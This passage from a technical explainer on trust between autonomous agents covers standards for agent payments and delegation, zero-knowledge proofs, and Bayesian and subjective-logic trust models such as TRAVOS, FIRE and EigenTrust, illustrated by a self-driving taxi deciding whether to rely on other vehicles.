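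The agent also drafts the mandate that the customer approves. If it misunderstands her and she doesn't notice, it can buy the wrong headphones even though every signature is valid.

### Where the standards stand

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced a new working group on how agents sign in on people's behalf and assigned its existing payments group to write specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google contributed AP2 to the alliance, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which the two companies developed together. According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how the parties communicate a customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and shops can check independently.

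Neither is a finished FIDO standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups as still developing specifications, starting from the two contributions. In September, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still listed the main tasks as work to be done. One of his requirements is that people can withdraw an agent's authority at any time. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, which limits the damage from a mandate that nobody withdraws.

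EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a payment see information about what the consumer authorised.

Much of the discussion at the IETF concerns OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that an existing extension can list every agent in a chain but not the limits that applied at each step. The server that issues the permission also writes the list alone, without a signature from the agent that delegated the task. Their proposed record would address both problems, but it is a first draft that expires on 8 December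 2026.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to reconstruct what happened when a chain of agents goes wrong. For example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. It contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. To get a refund, she has to show which of the three agents made the mistake. Under the proposal, the user's software, the agents and the services each record their own part under a shared identifier. Independent parties can store the records, since an agent's own log won't convince anyone who doubts the agent.

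The IETF has not adopted this design. In May, Kühlewind requested a session to form a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), and the request's document history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July. A session did take place at the November meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan attended. The architecture, last revised in September, remains an individual draft with no formal standing.

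Flanagan's main concern is privacy. An instruction to an agent can reveal much more than a web visit. For instance, it can reveal that someone needs a flight suited to a medical condition to attend a job interview they are hiding from their employer. AP2 reduces this exposure by having the agent show each verifier only the limits it needs to check. But a full audit trail requires linking records across companies, and pseudonym certificates prevent that kind of linking on the road. A designer can reduce the conflict by letting investigators link the records only after a dispute begins.

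### Proving a claim without showing the records

Some agents need to prove facts about the world as well as their permissions. In *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. One candidate's agent claims that its firm meets the specification, has low emissions and is financially sound. The manufacturer's agent cannot check these claims because the records are confidential and the firms have never dealt with each other.

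CCTI plans to combine two methods. An *attestation* ties a piece of data to its source, as when a meter signs each of its readings. A *non-disclosing proof*, usually called a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement about the data is true without revealing the data. Suppose the manufacturer wants a supplier that emits less than 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The supplier's meter signs twelve monthly readings. The supplier's computer then produces a proof that it holds a validly signed reading from that meter for each month, and that the readings add up to less than 500 tonnes. The manufacturer's agent can verify the proof without learning any of the readings.

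The centre opened in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the Scaling Trust programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify one another securely, and has nearly £50 million in funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice to applicants. One reason for starting now, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, is that advanced cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered money for open-source tools and fundamental research. CCTI's central hypothesis is that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise would not.

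A proof is only as reliable as the data it starts from. If a factory emits 600 tonnes but its meter reads 20% low, the signed readings will total 480, and the proof that it emits less than 500 will pass. It will also pass if the factory has a second chimney with no meter. The proof rules out changes made after the meter signed the readings, but it can't detect a sensor error or a false entry in the original record.

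CCTI argues that human auditors are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. Someone still has to calibrate the meter and check for a second, unmetered chimney, but one inspection could support many negotiations before the next is due.

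## Estimating reliability from direct experience

Certificates let the taxi record what it sees under the right fleet and software version. It then has to use those records to estimate the probability that the next van will stop, which it can compare with the reliability it requires.

### What counts as a case

The most direct evidence of the van's reliability is whether it stopped when it promised to. The taxi can also compare what the van reported with what its own sensors measured. These comparisons accumulate much faster, because a vehicle broadcasts its position and speed constantly but promises to yield perhaps once per meeting. However, they show only whether the van reports accurately, and a van can report its speed accurately and still drive through junctions where it promised to stop.

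In both situations the sensors measure continuously, and the designer needs a rule that divides the measurements into good and bad cases. *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives such rules for a platoon, a column of vehicles that keep a fixed gap. A vehicle earns a good case if it meets three conditions throughout a set period. The gap it reports must stay close to both the gap the leader asked for and the gap a neighbour's sensors measure. Its speed must pass the same two tests, and its acceleration must never change abruptly. Any breach makes a bad case. The taxi could use a simpler rule that counts a case as good if the van stays behind the line from the promised moment until the taxi has cleared the junction. The taxi then keeps two counts, r for good cases and s for bad ones.

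Such a rule ignores how serious each violation is. A van that rolls ten centimetres over the line adds 1 to s, and so does one that crosses at full speed. Cheng and colleagues suggest penalising more dangerous behaviour more heavily. The length of time counted as one case also matters. If the taxi measures one four-second stop ten times a second and counts every reading, it records 40 good cases from a single decision by the van.

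Some events should add to neither count. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes vehicles and roadside sensors that send the objects they detect to a shared computer. The computer estimates each vehicle's field of view from laser measurements and compares the vehicle's list with what it should have been able to see. Failing to report a pedestrian counts against a vehicle if the pedestrian was in plain view, but not if a lorry blocked the view. Meetings in which the taxi hesitates and the van goes first should not count either.

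Cheng and colleagues assume that the observer's sensors are always accurate. If the taxi's radar is misaligned, even accurate reports from vans will fail the comparison. So if reports from several unrelated fleets suddenly start to fail, the fault is probably in the taxi.

### From counts to an estimate

The standard way to turn r and s into a trust estimate comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online trade. Let p again be the van's reliability. Before any evidence, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. If the cases are independent, a van with reliability p produces a particular sequence of r good and s bad cases with probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of p after the evidence is proportional to that expression. Scaling it so that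 the total is 1 gives a beta distribution, whose mean is:

estimated reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Eight good cases and two bad ones give a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. This is below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same effect as one good and one bad case seen in advance. The curve peaks at 0.8, and the mean and the peak are easy to confuse. In an example with seven good cases and one bad, Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the most likely value, but 0.8 is the mean and the peak is at 0.875. The taxi should use the mean because it is the probability that the next case turns out well.

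The method is cheap to run. The taxi stores two numbers and adds 1 to one of them after each case.

The same record can take the form of an *opinion* in subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. As Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, sets out, an opinion has three parts that add up to 1, together with a starting assumption called the base rate:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
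- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated reliability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty. With eight good cases and two bad, belief is 0.667, disbelief 0.167 and uncertainty 0.167, so a base rate of 0.5 again gives 0.75. The 2 in these formulas is the weight of the starting assumption. *PaTAS* (2025), which presents a framework for tracing trust through neural networks, notes that some uncertainty always remains because this weight is above zero.

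An opinion contains no more information than r, s and the base rate, but it separates ignorance from mixed evidence. On Marsh's scale, a trust value of zero could mean either. An opinion about a complete stranger has an uncertainty of 1, while an opinion about a van with five good cases and five bad has a belief and a disbelief of 0.417 each and an uncertainty of 0.167. Both give an estimate of 0.5. Opinions also make it easier for the taxi to give less weight to other agents' reports and combine them.

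### Why 0.75 from ten cases differs from 0.75 from a thousand

A van with 750 good cases and 250 bad also has an estimate of 0.75, but the range of plausible reliabilities is much narrower. With ten cases, the taxi can calculate a 95% probability that the reliability is above 0.53, and with a thousand, that bound rises to 0.73.

Suppose the required reliability is 0.7. Both records meet this threshold on the mean, which is enough for one isolated decision. For a policy that covers thousands of meetings with the same fleet, the lower bound is a safer guide, and only the longer record meets the threshold on that measure.

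One more case also changes the ten-case estimate much more than the thousand-case estimate. Another failure lowers the ten-case estimate from 0.75 to 0.69, which is below the requirement, and another success raises it to 0.77. With a thousand cases, either result changes the estimate by less than 0.001. The taxi therefore has good reason to pay for a check when it has ten cases and almost none when it has a thousand. If a designer stores only the 0.75, the taxi lacks the information it needs to make that choice.

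### Trustees that change

The beta estimate assumes that p never changes, but vans wear out and their owners replace the software. Suppose a van stops correctly 1,000 times and then, after a fault, fails every other time. After 20 more cases, ten of them failures, the estimate is still 0.989.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The taxi multiplies both counts by this factor before adding each new case. With a factor of 0.9, the latest case has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the estimate is based on the equivalent of about ten full-weight cases. For the faulty van, the estimate drops to about 0.55 after the same 20 cases.

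Forgetting makes the estimate depend on the order of events. *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues, 2022) calculates the estimate for eight good and two bad outcomes with a forgetting factor of 0.8. It is 0.799 if the failures came first and 0.567 if they came last. If the trustee's reliability is constant, the difference between these estimates is entirely noise.

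A short memory also limits how high the estimate can go. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the count of good cases never exceeds 10, so even a van that never fails cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917. Reaching 0.999 requires a factor of about 0.999, which gives a memory of a thousand cases and again makes the estimate slow to respond, so no single factor allows both a very high estimate and a quick response when reliability falls.

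Another approach is to model how the trustee's reliability changes. *HMM-based Trust Model* (ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen) uses a hidden Markov model, in which the trustee switches between states that the trustor cannot observe, each with its own reliability. In the paper's two-state example, the trustee succeeds 95% of the time in the good state and 5% in the bad one. Before each new case, it has a 10% chance of switching if it is in the good state and a 12% chance if it is in the bad one. The trustor uses the outcomes to infer which state is more likely and predict the next case.

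The table applies the three methods to a trustee with a long run of successes, using the numbers from that example for the hidden-state model.

| Estimate | Simple counts (1,000 good cases) | Forgetting factor 0.9 | Two hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.856 |
| After one failure | 0.998 | 0.833 | 0.376 |
| After two failures in a row | 0.997 | 0.758 | 0.178 |
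| After one failure, then one success | 0.998 | 0.842 | 0.800 |

The hidden-state model reacts and recovers fastest. This suits a van with a loose sensor cable, which works perfectly for a while and then not at all. The model would poorly describe a van that fails at random once in a thousand stops, because every isolated failure would look like a breakdown.

In simulations, ElSalamouny and colleagues found that the hidden-state model predicted better than any forgetting factor when the trustee changed state often. When the trustee rarely changed, a well-chosen forgetting factor was slightly better, but they saw no formal way to choose one from the outcomes alone. A short memory only helps if the trustee usually stays in one state for longer than the memory lasts. Otherwise, the recent cases come from a state the trustee has probably left, and a long-run average is a better guess.

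Parhizkar and colleagues tested a third option, which keeps the simple counts and adds an alarm. After each case, the alarm measures how far the outcome fell short of the running average, subtracts an allowance of 0.05 and adds the result to a total. If the total rises by more than 12 from its lowest point, the trustor stops dealing with that trustee. They simulated one trustor choosing among ten trustees, of which between 20% and 80% changed their behaviour in one of five ways. They tested 20 combinations of the share that changed and the type of change. The alarm led to significantly fewer failed interactions than a forgetting factor of 0.8 in 13 combinations and significantly more in one. It was better than a hidden-state model in ten and never significantly worse.

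The differences were often small. When 20% of the trustees began well and later turned bad, the failure rate was 16.5% with the alarm, 17.1% with forgetting and 17.8% with simple counts. The setting was also easier than a road junction, because the trustor could drop a doubtful partner and choose another, while the taxi has to deal with whichever van arrives. The drops in reliability were also large, from 0.7 or more to 0.3 or less. With an allowance of 0.05, the same alarm would probably miss a fall from 0.999 to 0.96, even though that multiplies the failure rate by 40. A designer can make the alarm more sensitive, but then ordinary bad luck will trigger it more often.

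### Good records that hide bad behaviour

In the platoon simulations by Cheng and colleagues, a vehicle that attacked on its first trip lost trust very fast, while one that attacked after several good trips lost it slowly. Losing trust slowly is sensible if the failure was a chance event, but dangerous if the vehicle has changed or if somebody built up the record to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through earlier honest sales.

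One defence is to weight each case by what was at stake, which Jøsang and Ismail's method allows. A hundred sales of $10 would then count for no more than one sale of $1,000. The taxi should likewise give more weight to stops on a busy afternoon than to stops on an empty street. But a heavily weighted stop is still only one observation, so the taxi cannot use the total weight to decide how sure it is.

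Another defence is to weight bad cases more heavily than good ones. Hallyburton and Pajic do this because they think trust should take a lot of consistent data to build and little inconsistent data to lose. This weighting also causes more false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, tested the method on simulated traffic in which one vehicle reported an object that did not exist. Quadrupling the penalty for bad cases raised the share of attackers caught from 11% to 36%, but also raised the share of honest vehicles flagged from 10% to 32%.

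Giving failures extra weight also means that the result is no longer a probability. If each failure counts four times, eight good cases and two bad ones give 9/18, or 0.5, although the best estimate of the van's reliability is still 0.75. The taxi can't sensibly compare 0.5 with a threshold calculated from gains and losses. It should instead account for caution through L when it calculates that threshold.

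Some failures deserve a stronger response because they contradict an assumption behind the whole record. If the taxi has counted 1,000 good stops on the assumption that the van's brakes work on wet roads, and it then sees the van slide on one, those stops are weak evidence of how the van will brake on the next wet day. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies opinions to the claims in engineers' arguments that a system is safe. When monitoring contradicts a claim, the method moves belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so a long record cannot outweigh the contradiction.

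### Failures too rare to count

We can't tell from a record without failures exactly how often the van fails, but we can put an upper bound on the rate. If the failure rate is f, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

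After forty clean stops, the bound is about 7%, so the taxi can be 95% sure only that the van's reliability is above 0.93. The number of clean cases it needs grows in proportion to the strictness of the requirement:

- 29 for a reliability of 0.9
- about 3,000 for 0.999
- about 60,000 for 0.99995, the figure derived earlier from a yearly limit on a passenger's risk of death

One failure raises the number of cases required from 3,000 to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. The mean reaches 0.999 much sooner, after 998 clean cases, but the failure rate could then still be three times the allowed rate.

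The cases must also be independent, and on the road they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 stops took place over 30 days, and the vans fail because of something that affects a whole day, such as ice or a fault in the positioning service. The taxi then has closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Pooling records from many vans in one fleet raises the count quickly but does not solve this problem, because the same fault can make them all fail on the same morning.

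Keeping the measurements behind each case helps a little. If the van used to halt two metres before the line and now halts twenty centimetres before it, every stop still counts as good, but the shrinking margin is a reason for the taxi to slow down. A trustor will not gather enough cases by itself to check the strictest reliability requirements. It also has to rely on the manufacturer's testing, or make failures less harmful so that it can accept lower reliability.

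### Software updates and new conditions

The forgetting factor is meant for gradual change, but a software update can alter every van in a fleet overnight. If the taxi keeps the old counts in full, it may rely on 3,000 good stops made under software the vans no longer run. If it deletes the counts, it loses months of evidence with each update, although most updates change little.

A compromise is to keep a fraction of the old record. If the taxi keeps 10% of 3,000 clean cases, it starts the new version with the equivalent of 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The right fraction depends on what changed. A new map of parking bays hardly matters at a junction, whereas a new planner might justify starting from nothing. The taxi can't tell what changed from the version number, so a person who knows the contents of the release has to set the fraction, and the fleet's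 owner has an interest in a high one. It also makes sense to discount old successes more than old failures, at least until there is evidence that the new version fixes those failures, because otherwise a firm could clear a bad record by publishing an update.

A change of conditions, such as the first day of snow, calls for the same treatment. When the taxi has simply not met a fleet for a while, Hallyburton and Pajic's method gradually moves the estimate back towards its starting point, so uncertainty grows as the evidence ages.

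### Agents without a record

When an agent has no experience with another, its estimate of the other's reliability depends entirely on its starting assumption. Cheng and colleagues begin with belief and disbelief at 0, uncertainty at 1 and a base rate of 0.5, which puts an unknown vehicle's reliability at 0.5, lower than that of most real vehicles. The base rate still matters while evidence is scarce. In an example from Jøsang's slides, two good cases and one bad with a base rate of 0.9 give an estimate of 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, the same three cases give 0.6.

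The taxi can base a better starting estimate on similar agents. Suppose the delivery vans it already knows have an average reliability of 0.98, and individual vans typically differ from that average by about 0.02. A beta distribution with that mean and spread is equivalent to about 48 observed cases, so the taxi can treat a new van as if it had already seen 47 good cases and one bad. After one failure, the estimate falls to 0.96. If the taxi gave the same average the usual weight of only two cases, one failure would lower the estimate to 0.65. The more the known vans differ from one another, the fewer cases their average counts for.

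Borrowing a group's starting estimate for a stranger works only if the stranger really belongs to the group. Attackers will want to copy any feature that earns a high starting estimate, so the taxi should rely on a signed certificate of the fleet and software version and ignore a logo on the door. Hallyburton and Pajic more cautiously give new agents a very uncertain starting estimate, to limit their influence until they have a record.

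The trustor can also run trials in which a failure does little harm. A company considering another firm's coding agent can give it 29 small tasks whose correct answers the company already knows. If it gets them all right, the company can be 95% sure that the agent's reliability on such tasks is above 0.9. The taxi's easiest trial is to watch how the van treats other vehicles on the way to the junction. In the intersection design by Cheng and colleagues, roadside units systematically check whether each vehicle keeps to its path and the speed limit. The resulting opinion is available to their AIM-Trust system before the vehicle asks to cross.

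A trustee that behaves well in trials, when little is at stake, may not do so when the stakes are higher. A trustor can reduce this problem by mixing trials with real work so that the trustee cannot tell which is which. Even then, the trustor learns only about the kind of task it tried.

### One estimate or one per task

A common objection to trust scores is that a single number hides differences between tasks. Liu and colleagues show how serious this can be when vehicles share lists of the objects they see and an attacker corrupts just one entry, for example by leaving out an oncoming car while another vehicle is turning across its path. If the attacker reports nine objects correctly and one wrongly in every frame, its pooled record settles at 90% correct. Watching for longer does not help, because correct and incorrect reports keep accumulating in the same ratio.

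A separate estimate for each task avoids this but leaves less evidence for each one. To show a reliability of 0.999 in all four combinations of wet or dry roads and day or night, the taxi needs about 12,000 failure-free cases instead of 3,000. Separate estimates also produce false alarms. If an agent is 90% reliable at each of 20 tasks and has done each one ten times, there is a 77% chance that it has failed three or more times on at least one task, so a trustor that judges the agent by its worst score will usually be reacting to chance.

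Starting the estimate for each type of task from the agent's general record avoids the worst problems of pooling all tasks and of judging each type alone. Suppose a coding agent has succeeded at 93 of 95 ordinary tasks but only two of five database migrations. Pooling all the tasks gives an estimate of 0.94, which is far too high for the next migration. Using only the migrations gives 0.43, but that is based on just five cases. If the company starts from the agent's record on the other tasks and gives it the weight of ten cases, the estimate for migrations is 0.78. As the agent does more migrations, their results will soon outweigh those ten cases.

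Liu and colleagues combine this idea with an alarm. Their system, SABER, keeps a general estimate for each vehicle. The alarm goes off when a vehicle repeatedly omits an object that others can see, or repeatedly reports one that no other vehicle confirms. SABER opens a separate beta estimate for that vehicle and object only after the alarm, starting from the vehicle's general record. The lowest of these estimates sets a ceiling on the trust in the vehicle, so correct reports about other objects can't make up for the false one.

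In simulated traffic with one invented object, SABER caught every attacker and flagged 5.6% of honest vehicles, while Hallyburton and Pajic's pooled method caught 11% of attackers and flagged 10% of honest vehicles. With one hidden object, the pooled method caught 97% of attackers and SABER caught 90%, but the pooled method flagged 15% of honest vehicles, compared with 3.5% for SABER. When Liu and colleagues replaced SABER's separate estimates with a pooled one and left the rest unchanged, detection at the same threshold fell to 75% for invented objects and 69% for hidden ones. These attacks lasted ten frames. SABER can miss attacks that last only one or two frames. It can also miss an attacker that keeps changing its target, because the evidence is then spread across many separate estimates.

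An agent's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings and on the trustor. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* criticises most hidden-state models for using only past outcomes and ignoring the circumstances of each interaction, which may explain why an agent changes its behaviour. Akbari, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System*, object that most methods treat agents as independent, although cooperating agents respond to one another. They tested a model of these mutual effects on robots crossing an intersection without signals. Similarly, if the taxi always edges forward while the van approaches, it may record hundreds of good stops that show only how vans respond to a pushy taxi. If an update then makes the taxi less pushy, the same vans may stop less often.

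Direct experience also doesn't help when the trustor cannot observe the result. The taxi needs other vehicles to report an oncoming car hidden behind a lorry, but it cannot check those reports with its own sensors. SABER compares such reports with those of other vehicles. If only one honest vehicle can see the spot and it has the same standing as the attacker, the system cannot tell which of the two conflicting reports is false.

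## Using other agents' reports and resisting false ones

The taxi will rarely meet one fleet's vans often enough to observe 3,000 clean stops itself, so it has good reason to ask other vehicles what they have seen. It must then decide how much to believe each answer and whether another answer would add anything to those it already has. Some answers may come from vehicles that benefit if the taxi believes them.

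### Discounting a report

Suppose a lorry reports an opinion about the van, with belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1. With a base rate of 0.5, the van's estimated reliability is 0.85, and the opinion corresponds to 16 good cases and two bad ones. The taxi trusts the lorry's reports at 0.75, so it *discounts* this one. It multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.75, which gives 0.6 and 0.075, and assigns the remaining 0.325 to uncertainty. The van's estimated reliability falls to about 0.76.

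Discounting the lorry's report by a factor of 0.75 removes more than three quarters of its evidence. The report rests on 18 cases, but the discounted opinion has an uncertainty of 0.325, which corresponds to only about four. However many cases the lorry has seen, the uncertainty stays at 0.25 or above, so the report can never count for more than six cases. To pass on the equivalent of 3,000, a source would need a trust of about 0.9993. This limit seems right, because a report shouldn't make the taxi surer of the van than it is of the lorry.

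*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) also discounts by a single probability. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which trust in the source is itself an opinion with its own uncertainty. Some plausible formulas fail. Under a simple rule that *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) considers, a source that is certain of its disbelief makes the trustor disbelieve completely, even if the trustor has no trust in that source. A vehicle that nobody trusts could then stop the taxi from relying on any van.

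### Adding evidence or averaging it

*Fusion* combines several opinions about the same agent into one. The right method depends on whether the sources saw different events.

If the lorry and a bus each watched the van on different days, their evidence adds up, and the taxi should use *cumulative fusion*. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the formula. With beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂:

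- combined belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- combined uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

This gives the same result as adding the counts of good and bad cases. If the lorry and the bus watched the same stops, the second report adds no new cases, so *averaging fusion* suits this situation. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) describes it as one where two observers assessed the same evidence but may have interpreted it differently. The table assumes that the bus sends the same report as the lorry and that the taxi trusts both at 0.75.

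| Opinion about the van | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate | Equivalent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry's report | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.85 | 18 |
| After discounting | 0.600 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.76 | about 4 |
| Lorry and bus, cumulative | 0.716 | 0.090 | 0.194 | 0.81 | about 8 |
| Lorry and bus, averaged | 0.600 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.76 | about 4 |

*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) points out that with three or more sources, some fusion methods give different results depending on which opinions the trustor combines first. Suppose three equally uncertain observers of the same stops estimate 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Averaging all three gives 0.8. Averaging the first two and then adding the third gives 0.75, because the third observer gets half the total weight. A designer should therefore keep the original reports and fuse them all at once. Keeping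 them also lets the taxi remove a report if it later learns that the source was lying.

### TRAVOS: weighing a source by its past accuracy

The figure of 0.75 for the lorry has to come from somewhere. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, derive it from what happened on earlier occasions when the trustor had a report from the same source. The trustor starts with its own record of the trustee and asks others only if that record leaves it too unsure. It then handles each report in four steps:

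1. It sorts the report by the reliability it implies. With five bands of equal width, the lorry's 0.85 falls between 0.8 and 1.
2. It looks up all the earlier cases in which the lorry gave a report in that band, about any vehicle, and counts how the taxi's own meetings with those vehicles turned out.
3. It forms a beta estimate from those outcomes and calculates the probability that the true success rate lies within the band. This probability is the lorry's accuracy.
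4. It moves the report's mean and its spread towards those of a state of complete ignorance, in proportion to the lorry's inaccuracy, and converts the result back into good and bad cases.

Suppose the taxi has had ten meetings with vehicles that the lorry put in the top band, and nine went well. The lorry's accuracy is then 0.68. The taxi reduces the lorry's 16 good cases and two bad ones to about 5.0 and 1.1, then adds these to its own counts.

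The last step also protects against made-up totals. In an example by Teacy and colleagues, a trustor has evidence equivalent to about 540 good cases and 280 bad, which gives an estimate of 0.66. A source that reports 200 of each lowers the estimate to 0.61, while one that claims 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51, although both reports have the same mean. TRAVOS sharply shrinks very large counts unless the source's accuracy is close to 1.

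Teacy and colleagues simulated a market with 101 providers and 20 sources, and compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta method that ignores reports far from the average. When half the sources gave the most misleading reports they could, TRAVOS improved with experience and the other method did not. When all the sources lied, both methods did worse than a trustor that always guessed 0.5, though TRAVOS did better of the two. The other method had a small early advantage when every source was honest but inaccurate, probably because the sources' errors averaged out. With half the sources lying and only ten past dealings with each, a trustor that combined reports with its own experience did worse for a time than one that used its own experience alone.

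TRAVOS would be hard to use for a taxi this cautious. A report that is accurate only to within a band 0.2 wide reveals little about whether a van meets a threshold of 0.999. A band from 0.999 to 1 would solve that, but the taxi would need about 3,000 meetings of its own with vehicles the lorry had recommended before it could be confident in the lorry's accuracy. Pseudonyms add to the difficulty because the taxi needs to recognise the lorry to keep a record of its reports.

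### FIRE and REGRET: combining several kinds of evidence

Other methods try to compensate for limited evidence by using more kinds of it. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines an agent's own experience, rules about roles, reports from witnesses, and references that the trustee collects from its past partners. A role rule might state that vehicles from the taxi's own fleet usually keep their agreements. Each kind of evidence produces a value between −1 and +1 and a reliability between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are more ratings and they agree more closely. FIRE then averages the values, weighting each by its reliability and by an importance that the user sets.

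Suppose all four kinds are equally important. The taxi's own experience gives 0.9 with a reliability of 0.3, the role rule gives 0.5 with a reliability of 0.6, witnesses give 0.4 with a reliability of 0.5, and references give 1.0 with a reliability of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.61. References carry little weight here, and they should, because a sensible trustee presents only its best ones. But a newcomer to the network can get them from the trustee immediately, without finding witnesses.

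In simulations with 100 providers of mixed quality, agents that used FIRE to choose providers gained about 40% more than those using an earlier model, SPORAS. Huynh and colleagues attribute this partly to FIRE's separation of direct experience from other agents' ratings. But they assumed that every agent reported honestly. A later version, in the thesis *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, adds an estimate of each reporter's credibility.

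Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* makes fuller use of group membership. A trustor combines its own experience of the trustee and the trustee's group with its own group's experience of both. For a taxi judging a van, this adds what other taxis in its group know about the van and the van's fleet. REGRET also builds general reputations from specific ones. In one example, a reputation for being a good seller is based 60% on product quality, 20% on price and 20% on punctual delivery.

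Weighted averages of this kind are suitable for choosing a seller, where a low price can make up for slow delivery. They are a poor guide at a junction, because a van's accurate position reports don't make up for its failure to brake. The taxi can use FIRE scores to rank two vans, but it can't compare a score of 0.61 with a required reliability of 0.999, because the scores aren't probabilities.

### EigenTrust: repeated averaging over a network

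FIRE and REGRET let each trustor form its own view of other agents. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina instead compute a single score for each member of a file-sharing network where attackers were spreading fake files. Each computer counts its good downloads from every other computer, subtracts the bad ones and treats negative totals as zero. It then divides each total by the sum of them all, so that its ratings of others add up to 1. Without that division, an attacker could give its allies unlimited ratings.

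Suppose three computers, A, B and C, rate each other. A has a total of eight for B and two for C, so it rates B 0.8 and C 0.2. B has a total of five for each of the others, so it rates both 0.5. C has a total of three for A and a negative total for B, so it rates A 1.0 and B 0. Every computer starts with a score of 1/3. In each round, a computer's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the current score of the computer that gave it. After the first round, A's score is 0.5 × 1/3 + 1.0 × 1/3, or 0.5.

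| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.293 | 0.273 |
| Final | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The scores settle at values that another round would not change. Mathematicians call such a set of values an eigenvector, hence the name. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Computers don't keep their own scores, because they could falsify them. Instead, several others calculate each computer's score separately, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement.

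Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only relative. Two computers with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. The method also gives a stranger the same score, zero, as a computer with a bad record. These drawbacks matter less to someone choosing the best of several copies of a file than to a taxi with one van in front of it.

### Whether trust carries over

EigenTrust assumes that computers which provide genuine files will probably also rate others honestly. This is reasonable when the main danger is an attacker who simply shares bad files. But supplying good files and judging other suppliers are different tasks. For example, a lorry with worn brakes may still observe other vehicles perfectly. An attacker can also exploit the assumption by supplying genuine files for months and then vouching for an accomplice.

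A trustor is safer keeping two estimates for each agent, one for what it does and one for what it reports, as TRAVOS does. Even a source that reports honestly may have had experiences that don't apply to the trustor. Teacy and colleagues note that reports are as good as direct experience only if the trustee behaves the same way towards everyone and all the observers classify outcomes alike. If a van reliably yields to lorries but pushes in front of small taxis, the lorry's accurate record of 16 good stops is of little use to a small taxi.

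Trust also weakens along a chain. Suppose the taxi knows the lorry only through a bus, and the bus only through a tram, with a trust of 0.75 at each of the three links. The taxi should discount the lorry's report once for each link, which multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.75 three times, or 0.42 overall, and lowers the estimate from 0.85 to 0.65. Most of what remains is the base rate. FIRE limits the length of such chains for this reason.

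### When many reports are worth few

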